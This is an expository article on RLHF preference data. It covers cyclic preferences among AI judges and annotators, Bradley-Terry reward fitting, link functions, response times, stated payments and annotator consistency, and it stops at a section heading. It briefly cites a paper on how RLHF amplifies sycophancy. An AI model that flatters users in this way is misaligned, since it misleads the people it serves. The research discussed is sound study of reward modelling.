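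The cycle rates in this work come from AI judges. Jahan and colleagues had three language models compare three answers to the same question, two at a time. The verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, or in half if the reported rates leave out triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. Either way, all three judges were more consistent than chance. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have different rates.

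A cycle in such a test can come from the order in which the answers are shown rather than from a cyclic preference among the texts. Suppose a judge always favors the first answer and sees the pairs as A and B, then B and C, then C and A. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5, the judges with more cycles, also matched human labels slightly less often after the answers were swapped, while GPT-4o's results hardly changed. A study of human annotators would need to vary the order of the answers for the same reason.

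### Cycles that researchers built

Some developers have designed models that can represent cycles, partly on the ground that human preferences contain them. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each answer gets a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, in place of a single score. In the simplest version the arrows have length one and lie in a plane. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the directions of the arrows for A and B, then

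$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\sin(\theta_B - \theta_A)\big).$$

If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\sigma(0.866)$, or about 70%. No set of reward scores or mixture of rankings could produce these probabilities.

On four sets of cyclic test data, this model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models got 50% to 63% right. A ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so if all three count equally, the Bradley-Terry scores should be judged against a maximum of 67% rather than 100%.

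More importantly, Zhang and colleagues constructed the cyclic preferences in the test, and nobody had actually expressed them. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rates answers separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Suppose the honesty ratings put C above A and A above B, while the helpfulness ratings put B above C. Using honesty to compare A with B, helpfulness to compare B with C, and honesty again to compare C with A gives a cycle. They collected between 216 and 363 such triples for each test set. The results show that the model can learn a cycle, but not that annotators produce cycles.

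The model also did better on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3%, and with 8 billion it rose from 90.6% to 91.9%. Since each test item has only two answers, the gain doesn't depend on correctly predicting circular preferences among three. It may simply come from the extra numbers making the model more flexible.

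*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by adding a cyclic term to the difference between ordinary reward scores. With a small base model, the combined model gained a further 1.2 percentage points over earlier models on a newer version of RewardBench. But the paper's synthetic tests also use data constructed from UltraFeedback, so they don't measure how common cycles are in human labels.

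### How many judgments it takes to show an order

Finding no significant cycle is weak evidence that annotators have a consistent order. The usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis and reject it only if the data strongly contradict it, so a small dataset will nearly always pass. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, uses the opposite null hypothesis, that weak stochastic transitivity fails. Rejecting it gives positive evidence of an order.

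The test measures how far the observed choices are from the nearest set of probabilities that would break the condition. Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each. The nearest violation leaves the first two rates alone and makes A and C tie. A tie is enough, because C would then do at least as well as A, and A would beat B, yet C would lose to B. With $n$ judgments per pair, the distance is

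$$T = 2n\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.040\,n.$$

At the usual 5% error rate, the test finds an order if $T$ is greater than 4.23. If the observed shares are exactly 60%, reaching that threshold takes 106 judgments per pair.

Observed shares vary, so a researcher who wants a good chance of success needs more. A rough calculation from Toyoda's formula gives the numbers needed for an 80% chance of confirming the order of three answers:

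| True share picking the better answer in every pair | Judgments needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 95 |
| 60% | about 210 |
| 55% | about 850 |

Toyoda's simulations use 100 to 900 judgments per pair. Ten answers to one prompt form 45 pairs, so 210 judgments per pair would total 9,450. The test would require more than that, because all 120 groups of three answers would have to pass. Developers who collect one or two judgments per pair can't use the test to confirm an order for individual prompts, but they could run it on a small sample of prompts.

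Passing the test would be evidence that the annotators' majority preferences fit a ranking. It would not by itself show that each annotator's preferences do, or that the Bradley-Terry formula holds.

### When a reward exists

Weak stochastic transitivity matters because it is almost exactly the condition under which a reward model can match majority preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward give the higher score to whichever of two answers more than half of annotators prefer. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter, so the result applies to any link function.

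If majority preferences have no ties or cycles, they are complete and transitive, so each answer can be scored by the number of other answers it beats. This is the representation theorem for order, applied to majorities.

Checking groups of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. The same argument shortens any longer cycle to three answers.

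To work out how likely a cycle is, Liu and colleagues first consider annotators who each rank the answers at random. With three annotators and three answers, there are $6^3 = 216$ combinations of rankings. A majority cycle occurs only if one annotator ranks the answers ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if they hold the reverse of those three rankings. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

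The risk grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so three random annotators would produce between six and seven cyclic groups on average. For $n$ answers and at least three annotators, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants whose values they don't specify. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as answers accumulate.

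Real annotators don't rank answers at random, so a second version of the theorem gives each answer a weight, and annotators tend to rank answers with larger weights higher. If the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, cycles still become almost certain as the number of answers grows, though the constants now depend on the number of annotators and the limits.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences. This follows if the few annotators are the only people whose preferences count, but not if they are a sample from a larger population. In the weighted version, the share of the whole population that ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$s are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a perfect reward for the population exists, and the cycles come from asking too few people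 about too many answers of similar quality. Recruiting more annotators for the same set of answers would make those cycles disappear, unless some weights were equal.

The theorem is more worrying for groups with real differences in taste, such as the poem readers who divide into three camps. Adding annotators would only make their cycle clearer. But a cycle may do little harm if it doesn't include the best answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A reward model could rank the fourth answer first and be wrong only about the order of the other three.

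### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with a cycle

Training doesn't stop when the preferences have no order. The fitting procedure still returns a score for every answer, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what those scores mean. For a single prompt, let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that annotators pick answer $i$ over answer $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons in which they see that pair. Apart from a constant, the loss that training drives down is

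$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

where KL measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one. The fit is a projection: it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, and pairs that annotators compare more often count for more. If the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, the weights make no difference given enough data, provided the comparisons link all the answers. If it is wrong, they help decide the scores.

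The 70% cycle illustrates the effect. Annotators pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. In the following table, these preferences stay fixed and only the number of comparisons between C and A changes.

| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Half as many | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
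| Equally many | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as many | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

With equal sampling, each answer wins one of its matchups 70% of the time and loses the other 70% of the time, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If annotators never compare C with A, the ranking is A, B, C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 84.5% of the time, when A would actually win 30%. If they compare C with A twice as often as the other pairs, the ranking is C, B, A. If they never compare A with B, it is B, C, A.

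Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial preferences, only some of which fitted the Bradley-Terry formula. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the formula held and 6.6 points when it didn't. In both cases the scores were approaching the closest Bradley-Terry model, but in the second case that model's probabilities still differed noticeably from the true ones.

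A good fit can also come from the way developers choose the pairs. Suppose every winning answer comes from one source and every losing answer from another, independently of each other. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability that the first source produces answer $y$, and $p_-(y)$ the probability that the second does. The odds that $y$ is the winner when it appears with $y'$ are then

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)},$$

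which is the Bradley-Terry formula with score $\ln\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$. Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can arrange this deliberately by using a strong model to write the chosen answers and a weak one to write the rejected answers. The labels would then fit a single ranking perfectly, even if no annotator had ever compared the answers.

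## Do differences between reward scores mean anything?

Suppose a reward model scores the rhyming goldfish poem 3, a plain poem 1 and the loose poem 0. If annotators' choices fit a single ranking, these scores may put the poems in the right order. But RLHF also relies on the distances between scores. It treats the gap between the rhyming and plain poems as twice the gap between the plain and loose poems, and a ranking alone can't support that comparison.

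### How much comes from the link function

If the Bradley-Terry formula holds and a developer knows the choice probabilities, the scores for a prompt are fixed except for a constant that can be added to all of them. Doubling every score, for example, would change the predictions. This is stricter than an interval scale, which would allow doubling, but it depends on assuming a logistic link.

Suppose annotators pick A over B 75% of the time and B over C two thirds of the time. The logistic link turns these rates into score gaps of 1.10 and 0.69 and predicts A will beat C 85.7% of the time. Thurstone's normal link predicts about 86.5%. The developer would need roughly 6,800 judgments of A against C for the difference between the predictions to exceed the usual margin of error, and about 13,700 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Both figures assume the developer knows the other two rates exactly.

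The inferred gap between reward scores depends far more on the link when one answer nearly always wins. For each link, the table gives the gap inferred from a choice probability as a multiple of the gap inferred from a choice probability of 75%.

| Choice probability | Normal link | Logistic link | Laplace link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
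| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

Sampling error is also largest for these lopsided pairs. After 100 judgments, the standard error of a reward gap estimated with a logistic model is about 0.2 if the two answers tie and about 1.0 if one wins 99% of the time. For this reason, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) advises comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

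Without an assumed link, the two rates in the example show only that A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C. If A's score is 1 and C's is 0, B's could be any value between 0 and 0.5. The logistic and normal links both give about 0.39, but they agree because the two curves have similar shapes.

A wrong link can also change which answers score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with two groups of two answers. In comparisons between the groups, the average log odds favor the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are higher on average for the second. The example is extreme because its preferences contain a cycle.

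One remedy is to learn the link from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) fits the scores using a standard curve, replaces that curve with the non-decreasing one that best matches the observed win rates, then refits the scores and repeats. The error on the training data never rises, though the procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The method improved predictions in tests on artificial data and on football, baseball and tennis results. But teams and players meet many different opponents, while Sun and colleagues note that annotators typically compare a given answer only once. Preference labels therefore do little to narrow down the curve.

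Other methods avoid estimating the link. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) trains the language model directly while leaving the link unknown. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses only the sign of a reward difference (which option is better), because a majority vote can estimate the sign without a known link. It does not recover the size of the difference.

### A condition for measuring differences

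Whatever the link, a model in which choice probabilities rise with the difference between two scores makes a prediction about any four answers:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) \ge P(C \text{ over } D) \;\Longrightarrow\; P(A \text{ over } C) \ge P(B \text{ over } D).$$

*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) calls this the quadruple condition. It follows from arithmetic. If $r(A)-r(B)$ is at least $r(C)-r(D)$, adding $r(B)-r(C)$ to both sides shows that $r(A)-r(C)$ is at least $r(B)-r(D)$.

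The condition implies strong stochastic transitivity, the requirement that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the rates for A over B and B over C. For three answers the two requirements are equivalent, but for four the quadruple condition demands more. Suppose annotators choose as follows:

| Pair | Share picking the first answer |
|---|---|
| A over B | 70% |
| B over C | 60% |
| C over D | 60% |
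| A over C | 72% |
| B over D | 75% |
| A over D | 80% |

The ranking is A, B, C, D, and every group of three satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. But no scores can produce these win rates through any link function that increases with the score difference. Because A beats B more often than C beats D, A should beat C at least as often as B beats D. Instead, A beats C 72% of the time, and B beats D 75% of the time. A developer would need about 3,400 judgments of each of those two pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this three-point difference.

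In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that the quadruple condition, together with two others, guarantees a scale on which a higher choice probability always means a larger difference. The first additional condition is that the set of options has no gaps, so if one option beats A 60% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, then for every rate in between, some option beats A at that rate. The second is that the rate at which A beats C varies continuously with the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. Only the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so it is an interval scale. Debreu's proof doesn't assume a particular link between differences and choice probabilities.

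No finite set of answers satisfies the no-gaps condition, which is why B's score could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5 in the earlier example. A developer could still test the quadruple condition on a sample of prompts with at least four answers each. Davidson and Marschak tested only that condition's consequences for groups of three options, and their options were bets.

### When order is enough

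RLHF raises a model's average reward, so the distances between scores can change which model looks better. When the poems score 3, 1 and 0, a model that writes the rhyming and loose poems equally often averages 1.5, which beats a model that always writes the plain poem and scores 1. Replacing each score with its square root keeps the poems in the same order, but the first model's average falls to 0.87 while the second model's stays at 1. If the labels support only an order, they give no reason to prefer either model.

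Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work as well. This is right when developers use the scores to select the best answer. If a developer has a model write ten poems and keeps the one with the highest score, taking the square root of every score wouldn't change which poem is kept. The transformation also wouldn't matter if training could make a model write the rhyming poem every time, because there would be no need to compare mixtures of poems.

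Sun and colleagues use this argument to justify a simpler kind of reward model. The model takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, without subtracting one score from another as the Bradley-Terry formula does.

The usual RLHF objective, however, depends on the size of the gap between scores, even when there is only one prompt. Its exact solution multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model writes the plain poem 90% of the time and the rhyming one 10% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the rhyming poem's score is higher by 1, the trained model should write it 45% of the time. If its score is higher by 2, the order of the two poems is the same, but the trained model should write the rhyming one 86% of the time.

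*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method that uses only labels of which answer is better can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Suppose a developer must choose between two possible models, each of which gives the better answer to a different prompt. Two developers might agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical labels, so any such method would give them the same model, and one of them would get the model they like less.

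The proof depends on the developer having to make such a trade-off. If a third model gave the better answer to both prompts, the order of the answers would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that trade-offs occur in practice. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

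The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues consider how to find the best answer to a prompt, while Whitfill and Slocum consider the average reward of models that can't be best at everything.

Whitfill and Slocum also work out which changes to the scores would leave a developer's ranking of all possible models intact. If $r$ represents the ranking, so does

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0,$$

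and no other function does. The constant $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt because every model faces the same prompts. The multiplier $a$ has to be the same for all of them.

The Bradley-Terry formula may not meet this requirement, even though it leaves only a constant for each prompt undetermined. Its unit comes from the noise in annotators' choices, which may be greater for some prompts than for others. If two improvements are equally valuable to the developer but annotators are twice as noisy about the second, they might pick the first improvement 88% of the time and the second only 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit would then give the first a gap of 2 and the second a gap of 1.

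Even with constant noise, the choice probabilities don't show that reward scores are the right numbers to average. The strengths $v=e^r$ from Luce's theory give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair. Three answers with scores of 0, 2 and 3 have strengths of 1, 7.4 and 20.1. An even mixture of the worst and best answers has a lower average score than the middle answer (1.5 versus 2) but a higher average strength (10.5 versus 7.4).

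Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call numbers of this kind "relatively cardinal" because they are unique up to zero point and unit only within a chosen format, such as one that represents choices by differences. Baccelli and Mongin don't consider this a fatal defect. But a developer who wants to average the numbers needs a reason to choose one format over another, and pairwise choices don't provide that reason.

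### A spelling error and a dangerous medical error

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes that each label records only which answer is better. A defender of the Bradley-Terry model could reply that choice probabilities contain more information, because annotators should agree more often about large improvements than about small ones.

Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that the second has an obvious spelling error. In the other pair, the first answer gives accurate health information and the second gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would pick the first answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both pairs about the same difference in reward score, even though correcting the medical advice matters far more. In another example, one model corrects a critical medical error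 on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and a rival makes small improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The rival wins on two of the three prompts, although the medical correction is worth 250 times as much as the two small improvements combined.

Davidson and Marschak were aware of a similar difficulty. They cite an old rule from perception research that differences people notice equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Someone who always takes six cents over five will also always take a fortune over nothing, although the second difference is larger. Their theory therefore assumes that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and they had no solution for a set of options that breaks this assumption.

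Baccelli and Mongin's objection would hold even if the unanimous cases were removed. They argue that the conditions used to derive a scale from choice frequencies concern only those frequencies, not how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, so nothing justifies reading differences on the scale as strengths of preference. On this view, a gap of 2 between the scores of two poems measures how reliably annotators pick one over the other, but not how much better it is.

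This seems right about what the conditions prove, but frequencies can still be evidence of strength. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes it as one of the most robust findings in psychology that people judge more accurately as the difference between two stimuli grows. If annotators prefer poem A to poem B 90% of the time and poem C to poem D 60% of the time, and the comparisons are otherwise alike, A's lead over B is probably larger than C's lead over D. The spelling and medical cases differ in other ways, because one involves two nearly identical texts and the other may require medical knowledge.

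### Similar answers are easier to compare

An experiment with rectangles of known area shows how similarity affects choice probabilities. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes how Tversky and a colleague asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger rectangle in each pair. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and participants comparing them picked each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. Participants picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape.

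The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but the logistic link would give a gap of 1.73 for the first and 0.71 for the second. The choices also violate strong stochastic transitivity, and therefore the quadruple condition, so no link based on differences alone could fit them.

The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar point with a story about a child who can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between the new bicycle and the pony. If a near-certain choice meant a large difference in value, the bell should have been enough to make the child choose the new bicycle over the pony.

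He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{d(A,B)}\right).$$

Here $u$ is the value of an option, $F$ is an increasing curve, and $d$ measures how different the two options are. Thurstone's general formula is one example, because it divides the difference between two typical impressions by the spread of that difference. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon prove that choices fit a model of this kind exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at a higher rate than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal.

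This condition holds in several experiments where strong stochastic transitivity fails. In one, 21 students at the California Institute of Technology chose between lotteries. They picked one lottery over a slightly worse version of it 95% of the time, but picked it over a very different lottery that they liked as much as the worse version only 78% of the time. Female túngara frogs choosing among recorded mating calls showed the same pattern. They preferred call B to call A 63% of the time and A to C 84% of the time, but B to C only 69% of the time.

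The extra flexibility means that choices among a finite set of options don't determine the distances between their values, though they do reveal the order of those values and some facts about which pairs are more alike. A small gap in value between similar answers can produce the same choice probability as a large gap between very different ones.

The Bradley-Terry model can assign a larger reward gap to a spelling correction than to the removal of dangerous medical advice. When two answers differ by a single misspelled word, nearly everyone will notice the mistake and pick the corrected version. Two long medical answers may differ in structure, tone and detail, and some annotators will miss the dangerous sentence in one of them. If 99% of annotators reject the misspelled answer and 80% reject the dangerous one, the fitted gaps will be 4.6 and 1.4, making the spelling correction look more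 than three times as important.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log odds of picking A over B as the difference in their rewards, multiplied by how much attention annotators give it, plus a default leaning toward one of the answers. If annotators pick A 75% of the time, the log odds are about 1.1, which fits many differences in reward. With no default leaning, the difference could be 1.1 with an attention multiplier of 1, or 2.2 with a multiplier of one half. B could even be better by 1, if the multiplier is 1 and the default leaning is 2.1 toward A. Any set of rewards can reproduce the labels exactly with suitable default leanings, so collecting more labels of the same kind cannot determine even the order of the rewards. If there are no default leanings, the labels determine the order but not the distances between rewards.

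*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that in random utility models where liking one answer goes together with liking another, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give the same pairwise choice probabilities.

Judgments of single answers can supply some of the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats each answer's reward as normally distributed, with its own average and standard deviation. Pairwise labels can't determine both, because multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Annotators can provide more information by also judging whether each answer exceeds a lower threshold, set at 0, and a higher one, set at 1. If an answer exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50%, its average reward and standard deviation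 must both be 1. These judgments are ratings rather than comparisons, and they help with trade-offs between prompts only if annotators apply the same thresholds to every prompt.

### What response times can add

How long an annotator takes to choose is also informative, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this pattern can reveal preferences when choice probabilities alone cannot.

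Specialists know that researchers can't infer from choice probabilities which of two options a person prefers on average unless they assume something about the shape of the noise. Suppose an annotator likes A more than B by 1 point on 60% of occasions, and likes B more than A by 4 points on the other 40%. She picks A more often, but B is better by 1 point on average. A model that assumes symmetric noise would wrongly rank A above B.

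Response times can rule out this kind of case. If B's occasional advantage is large, the annotator should pick B quickly when she picks it. So Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look at the tally of picks made within one second, two seconds, and so on. If A is ahead or level at every time limit, then A is at least as good on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Formally, with $p$ for the share of picks that go to A,

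$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

where $F_A(t)$ is the share of picks for A that take at most time $t$, and $F_B(t)$ is the same for B. The result assumes only that larger momentary differences produce faster choices. It doesn't require knowing how much faster.

If the noise is symmetric, researchers can also use response times to compare distances. Suppose an annotator picks A over B 80% of the time. The momentary difference falls below zero 20% of the time, so by symmetry it exceeds twice its average 20% of the time. Those occasions are the fastest quarter of her picks for A. The slowest time in that quarter therefore corresponds to a difference of exactly twice the average. If the corresponding time for A against C is shorter, A's lead over C is larger, so B is better than C. A researcher could learn this even if the annotator had never compared B with C.

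Applying these results directly would require many timed judgments of the same pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works with one judgment per pair. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. For example, if an annotator made three picks in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the first should have the largest gap and the third the smallest. Sorting each annotator's comparisons as a separate group keeps a generally quick person from seeming to have stronger preferences than a slow one. If a group contains only one comparison, the method's loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

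Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on artificial data with simulated response times. It matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so the times were responsible for it. The experiment with language models used agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference, so it provides no evidence about how long people take to compare AI answers.

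Real response times might be much less informative. An annotator may need several minutes to compare two long answers about medication but only seconds to compare two short poems, mostly because the answers take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping comparisons by features such as text complexity, but the method then compares the strength of preferences only within each group, so it can't be used to decide whether a medical correction matters more than a better rhyme.

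### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators directly how much an improvement is worth to them. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and a colleague made a similar proposal in 1955, suggesting that one preference is stronger than another if a person would pay more to satisfy it. Ten years later, Suppes and Luce still knew of no experiment that had used this method to measure differences in utility.

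Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The answer pairs came from Anthropic's HH dataset and from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Annotators put the better answer on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. This reportedly took about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing.

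The amounts look sensible in the two examples that Whitfill and Slocum give. An annotator assigned 6.34 to the preference for a full explanation of common data structures over an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message. The preference for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" over another accurate one received 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation and plotted them together. The distribution had a single peak, sharper than a logistic distribution's, and its tails fell away faster. They take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but it is weak because the model assumes logistic noise when people judge the same pair repeatedly, while the plot combines single judgments of thousands of different pairs. Its shape therefore also depends on which pairs the researchers collected.

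They then trained one model on the amounts and another, with DPO, on the choices alone. On new pairs, the first model predicted the stated amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than the DPO model. This shows that the amounts contain learnable information that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't recover from the choices. But only the first model was trained to predict the amounts, so the comparison can't show that they measure how much an improvement matters.

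In a better test of the theorem, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. They also collected choices and amounts for each prompt. In 401 trials, training on amounts favored the model the annotator preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. Both methods counted as correct if the annotator was indifferent. The annotators' judgments of whole models agreed better with their stated amounts than with a count of wins.

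The results of ordinary training were more modest. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, training on amounts produced the preferred answer about as often as training on choices (51.6% and 51.1% of the time). Weighting the test pairs by their stated amounts raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that an AI model judged to differ mainly in style, training on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

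The method assumes that the amounts annotators stated, but never paid, reflect what they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and actual payments usually don't differ greatly, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals are a reason for caution, because the prices people put on bets often contradicted their own choices. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that a 5-dollar improvement is worth exactly five 1-dollar improvements, but someone with a small budget may value the fifth dollar more than the first. Baccelli and Mongin add that the value of money must not depend on which option a person has.

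The data also have more specific weaknesses. Each pair in the training data came from a single annotator, and on a small separate set the annotators agreed only about 67% of the time. Some labels don't refer to money, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried asking annotators to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation puts the values on a similar scale, but also removes any real difference in how much the annotators care.

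Stated amounts could still show that the dangerous medical error is worse than the spelling error, provided annotators recognize both. An annotator who doesn't notice that a dose is wrong has no reason to offer anything for the correct one.

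## Do annotators give the same answer twice?

An annotator's judgment, whether a choice between two poems, a score out of ten or a stated amount of money, is a poor measurement if the annotator would answer differently next week. Researchers can check this by asking again, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. The direct evidence about AI answers therefore comes from small studies, and the larger retests cover other kinds of choice.

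### From matching answers to an error rate

Suppose an annotator prefers the rhyming poem but has some probability $e$ of picking the other one by mistake on any given occasion. If her mistakes are independent and her preference stays the same, her two picks match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{same pick twice}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e).$$

If annotators repeat 80% of their picks, the error rate $e$ is about 11%. It would be about 5% if they repeated 90%, and about 28% if they repeated 60%. This is the simplest case of the true-and-error model, which Birnbaum (2020) applies to choices between bets in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*.

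A reward model that always predicted the true preference would match 89% of the original labels. Annotators labeling the same comparisons again would match only 80% of them, because an error in either the first or the second label can make the two differ.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that preferences stay the same. If 10% of annotators changed their minds between the two occasions, the error rate would be about 7% rather than 11%. If 20% changed their minds, the error rate could be zero. As in Jenke and King's surveys, a single repetition also can't show whether everyone made occasional mistakes or some people answered at random.

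Repeating several related choices can help distinguish circular preferences from careless mistakes. In the experiment that Birnbaum reanalyzed, 100 people chose between bets in 11 sets of three, and made every choice twice. In one set, the first bet paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, the second always paid £10, and the third paid £27, £5 or £5. Both times, 26 people picked the sure £10 over the first bet, the third bet over the sure £10, and the first bet over the third. Careless mistakes would rarely produce the same cycle twice, and Birnbaum estimates that about half of the participants truly had these circular preferences. The estimated share averaged 18% over all 11 sets, far above the rates in earlier experiments, although these bets were designed to provoke cycles. The model behind these estimates also fitted the set described here poorly, and participants had ranked the bets between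 the two rounds, which may have changed their preferences.

The estimated error rates ranged from 0 to 41% depending on the question. A dataset's average error rate could therefore obscure the difference between labels that are nearly perfect and labels that are close to random.

### The same AI answers three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct retest of preference labels. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The same AI model wrote both, but only one drew on a profile of the participant's life and tastes. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

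When annotators judged the same pair of answers a second time, they favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better. Partly because of this result, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

Agreement of 68% would imply an error rate of 20% if participants had to pick a side. They could also answer "about the same", and moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as changing sides. Participants in the full study answered "about the same" for about 18% of pairs. A person who answered at random but called 18% of pairs equal would favor the same side again only 41% of the time, so even the 58.6% is probably better than guessing.

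The sample is also very small. With 75 judgments, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 11 percentage points, and it would be larger if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. A gap as wide as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six. The study is suggestive mainly because larger studies found the same pattern.

The low rate is a little surprising, since the researchers had used an AI model to select pairs that differed substantially. But a participant might reasonably want a personal answer one day and a general one three days later.

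### Choosing between patients again and again

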